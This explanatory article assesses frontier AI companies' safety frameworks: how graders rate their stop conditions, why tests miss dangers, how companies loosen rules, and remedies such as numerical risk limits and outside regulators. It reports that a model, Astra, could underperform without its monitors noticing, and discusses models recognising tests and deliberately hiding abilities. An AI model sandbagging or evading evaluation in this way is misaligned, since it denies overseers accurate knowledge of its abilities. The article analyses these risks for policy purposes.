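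SaferAI's method also gives a company credit for having a process, whether or not it is any good. A company could score well even if it set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model or hired auditors who know little about AI. Graders would have to see internal documents and check whether the safeguards work to find such problems.

The choice of evidence can change how the companies rank. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta had made more explicit commitments to threat modeling and to monitoring released models. AI Lab Watch, a rating that also counts research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both results can be right, because SaferAI's rating covers promises, while AI Lab Watch covers a mixture of promises and actions.

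Outside graders cannot see some of what AI companies do. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It also has to assume that the companies' official reports are truthful.

### Whether a condition would trigger in time

A company cannot stop because of an ability it has not noticed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that tests miss one threshold crossing in ten, and that companies' models cross ten thresholds over a few years. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

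1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. Tests that catch nine crossings in ten sound reliable, yet they would more likely than not let a dangerous model through. If they missed only one in a hundred, the chance would still be almost 10%.

In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent. If every model learned to recognize the same kind of test, the tests might catch all ten crossings before that point and none after it. A shared weakness makes a long run of successes more likely, but it also makes any failure much worse. OpenAI has found that Astra can underperform without its monitors noticing, so this possibility is hard to dismiss.

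Companies also leave out some of the strongest tests. The Future of Life Institute reports that, for the flagship models it selected for its summer index, no company ran trials measuring how much the model helps human volunteers with a dangerous task. The institute also reports that external testers at OpenAI finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. A stop condition that depends on their findings would trigger too late to prevent damage during that period.

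Companies cannot test for dangers that nobody has thought of. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on committing to look for new kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for this in 2023, but its 2025 framework omits it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could at least search the research literature regularly and let testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers.

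A released model can also become more dangerous without changing. Attackers might find better ways to connect it to other tools, or the cost of getting useful work out of it might fall. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on watching for changes outside the model. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, partly because it takes account of its own progress in speeding up AI research. A company that tests only before release would learn of such a change from an incident.

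It is hard to estimate how often tests miss something, because there have been few confirmed crossings and no known catastrophe. A clean record is weak evidence when it is short. Imagine that companies have released 30 models with some dangerous ability, and that each release carried a 5% chance of catastrophe. They would still have about a one in five chance of avoiding one altogether:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

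The 30 releases would therefore show that the risk was probably not enormous, but not that it was small. Aviation engineers can learn from a great many uneventful flights and from accidents that harm a limited number of people, but AI companies may have no comparable way to learn about the risk of a pandemic or a loss of control.

### Whether a company would obey

The 2026 stops show that Anthropic and OpenAI will sometimes give up time or revenue, but they don't show that either company will stop whenever its framework requires it.

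A company can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. An earlier draft contained thresholds for hacking ability that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded. The August version had none. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4.

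The older version of Google DeepMind's framework defined one threshold for AI research partly by the example of progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. Version 3.0 mentioned only a substantial acceleration over historical rates. The company may have learned that the figure was poor, but without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting the threshold or weakening it.

Anthropic raised a similar suspicion in May 2025 when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers covered by its security standard, shortly before it had to meet that standard. The online commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* presumes that Anthropic could not meet the old version, which is a plausible guess, though Anthropic gave a different reason. The commentary also criticizes OpenAI for not saying which attackers it was protected against. Without that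 information, an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had followed its rule, even if the rule never changed.

The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold also work for a company that may lose money if it has. They need not be dishonest for this to affect the result. Suppose AI has really sped up a company's progress by a factor of 2.1, and its threshold is 2. Staff make five independent estimates, each unbiased but with a standard deviation of 0.2. If they always find a reason to prefer the lowest, the figure they report will on average be about

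2.1 − 1.16 × 0.2 ≈ 1.87

The lowest of five such estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. Every method would be defensible, and the company would still conclude it was below the threshold. Readers could notice this if they saw all five estimates, but companies often redact such evidence. METR could show how close Anthropic's estimate was to 2 only because it had seen the private version of the report.

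Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who served on the institute's panel, made a much stronger accusation in a comment the Future of Life Institute published in July. He said companies were planning to release new systems even if doing so was "demonstrably unsafe". Anthropic's current policy lets it go ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, but it does not contain a plan to release any model regardless of the evidence. OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra two months after Russell's comment, which is a clear counterexample. His claim that the companies had backed away from earlier commitments is better supported.

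The law gives companies some reason to keep the commitments that remain in their frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation, and vague commitments are hard to violate. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The regulations may therefore have some of the same weaknesses.

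### Whether obeying would keep the risk low enough

To answer whether its stop conditions are sufficient, a company would have to say how much risk it accepts. None of the twelve companies did so in terms of both the severity of a harm and its probability. xAI gave a severity figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm in the thousands of deaths. Neither said how likely such an event could be before the company would stop, so an event with a one in ten chance this year and an event with a one in a million chance could both fit the same definition.

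A company would also have to say how sure it needs to be. Imagine that a safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and that the reviewers are 90% confident in its reasoning. If the reasoning is wrong, they think the chance could be 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

which is about 1 in 900, nearly eleven times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. A framework that required a low estimate but said nothing about confidence would miss it.

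The conditions for resuming have the same gap. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. A company that stopped as promised could therefore resume after improving its safeguards far too little.

Even if every company kept its own risk low, the total might be too high. Suppose, again only for illustration, that five developers each add an independent 1% risk of catastrophe in a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

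1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9%. Each developer can truthfully call its share small. Nobody needs to use the marginal-risk argument or lower a standard because of a competitor for this to happen. If the risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance would reach about 39%:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

To keep the yearly total at 1%, each of the five companies would have to stay at about 0.2%. So a limit that is acceptable for one company can be about five times too high for an industry of five, and a sixth developer would widen the gap. No company can fix this by improving its own framework, because it doesn't control how many other developers there are.

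### Numerical risk thresholds

One proposed remedy is to state acceptable risk as a number. In aviation, regulators expect any one kind of catastrophic system failure on an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can then calculate from that limit how reliable each part must be. Stelling and colleagues want AI companies to do something similar. A company would state the most risk it will accept, model how a dangerous ability could lead to harm, and calculate how strong its safeguards must be once a model has that ability. If it could not make them strong enough, it would pause.

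Heron's developer could apply the method as follows. It decides to accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that somebody uses Heron to make a pathogen. It estimates that 20 groups will try each year, and that each would have a 2% chance of succeeding if Heron had no safeguards. The expected number of successes is

20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year

The safeguards must therefore let through no more than

0.001 ÷ 0.4 = 0.0025

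or one attempt in 400. This gives the testers a target that they can clearly miss. It also shows how much work a demanding limit requires. To have about 95% confidence that the safeguards meet it, they would need roughly 1,200 independent, realistic attempts without a single success:

0.9975¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The main objection is that the inputs are guesses. If 100 groups tried instead of 20, the same safeguards would leave five times the permitted risk. Unlike faults in an aircraft part, attackers also adapt and learn from one another, so one successful trick could defeat a filter that had passed every test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, sets out open questions about what rigorous numerical modelling should look like. A company that adopted a limit today would therefore be relying on methods that specialists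 have not settled.

Numbers can also make a weak argument look scientific. A company that wanted to release Heron could assume that only ten groups would try, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. But it would at least have to write the assumption down, where critics could challenge it, whereas a company that simply calls the risk "acceptable" makes the same kind of guess without showing it.

It is also unclear who should choose the limit. Almost every company scored 0% on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to accept. People who would bear the risk without sharing in the profits might choose a far lower limit than a developer would. Publishing risk estimates with honest uncertainty ranges would be a sensible first step, because regulators and the public could then debate the limit before anyone had to enforce it.

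### Wider safety margins

A company could instead accept that its tests are inaccurate and stop earlier. It might treat a model as dangerous when its score is well below the level that worries the testers. If this cut the share of missed crossings from one in ten to one in fifty, the chance of at least one miss in the earlier example would fall from 65% to about 18%:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The wider margin causes more false alarms. Suppose the company also assesses 40 harmless models, and the wider margin raises the share it wrongly flags from 5% to 30%. It would restrict 12 of them instead of 2. Customers would lose useful products, and staff who had seen many false alarms might take the next one less seriously. A company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to shrink the margin again.

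This objection is weaker when the response to an alarm imposes little burden, as when Anthropic added filters to Claude Opus 4. Wide margins therefore make most sense for triggering closer testing and low-burden safeguards, and a narrower margin for triggering a full stop.

A margin also needs a unit of measurement, and Anthropic's early sixfold buffer depended on forecasts the company could not make with confidence. More frequent testing reduces the need for such forecasts. Naver promises to test every three months or when performance has increased sixfold, whichever comes first, and scored 90% for this. Frequent tests take time, but they make it less likely that a model will pass a threshold between them.

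A safety margin does not help if a model hides an ability completely. Lowering the danger threshold on a test from 60% to 40% will catch a model that scores 50% because testers failed to draw out its full ability, but it will not catch one that deliberately scores 10%. To detect such a model, companies need evidence that does not depend on its cooperation, such as records of what it does when it has no reason to think anyone is testing it.

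### Outside bodies that decide

If a company's interests distort its judgement, someone else could make the decision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, and companies that concealed known risks would face penalties.

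A common standard would replace the thresholds that companies now write for themselves, and it could account for the industry's total risk. It would also protect careful companies from losing customers to careless ones, at least within the United States.

Governments, like developers, can move fast enough to stop a model when they want to. Within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to suspend it, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. But these orders are a poor model for a stop condition because a company could not have used a published threshold to predict when one would be issued or what would end it.

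Critics of outside control doubt that officials would understand the models as well as the people who built them, and a slow regulator could delay the release of a harmless model for months. An agency could also grow too close to the companies it supervised, or use its power for political or commercial ends. An American decision would not bind a developer in China. In response to the doubt about expertise, the proposal cites other dangerous technologies that the government has learned to manage. That is a fair reply over the long run, though nuclear regulators did not have to revise their standards every few months. Embedded examiners would help, since they could learn about new models while companies were still training them.

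The leading companies support outside decisions in principle, with conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having an option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, this support depended in each case on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the three offered to pause first or specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would rule on disputes. Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own, but it chose the length of the delay itself.

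### The companies' case for flexibility

Companies answer most demands for stricter conditions by saying they do not yet know enough to write them. Anthropic describes its policy as a "living document" that it will update as it learns about capabilities, risks and safeguards. Two of its early commitments, a rule on self-replication and a confusing definition of a doubling in AI progress, needed correcting. If a company had to follow such mistakes exactly, it might spend its safety budget on the wrong danger.

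Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. The researchers accept that flexibility is useful while companies are still learning. But they worry that lawmakers now use the safety frameworks to hold companies to account, and documents written for experiments are badly suited to that purpose.

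A company could serve both purposes by making precise promises and publicly explaining any change to them. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with doing this when it dropped its promise to pause, although the institute's reviewers still want the promise back. A notice period before a weaker rule took effect would also help, because an explanation lets outsiders judge the reason for a change but does not protect anyone who was relying on the old promise.

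The case for flexibility is also much stronger for some parts of a stop condition than for others. In SaferAI's grading, combining the best available passages on risk analysis and evaluation would earn only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this part well. Doing the same for governance would earn 75%, while the median company scored 20%, and boards, risk officers and internal auditors are already familiar from other industries. Uncertainty about AI may excuse a company for not knowing exactly where a threshold should be, but it is a poor reason not to say who can order a stop or who must agree before work resumes.
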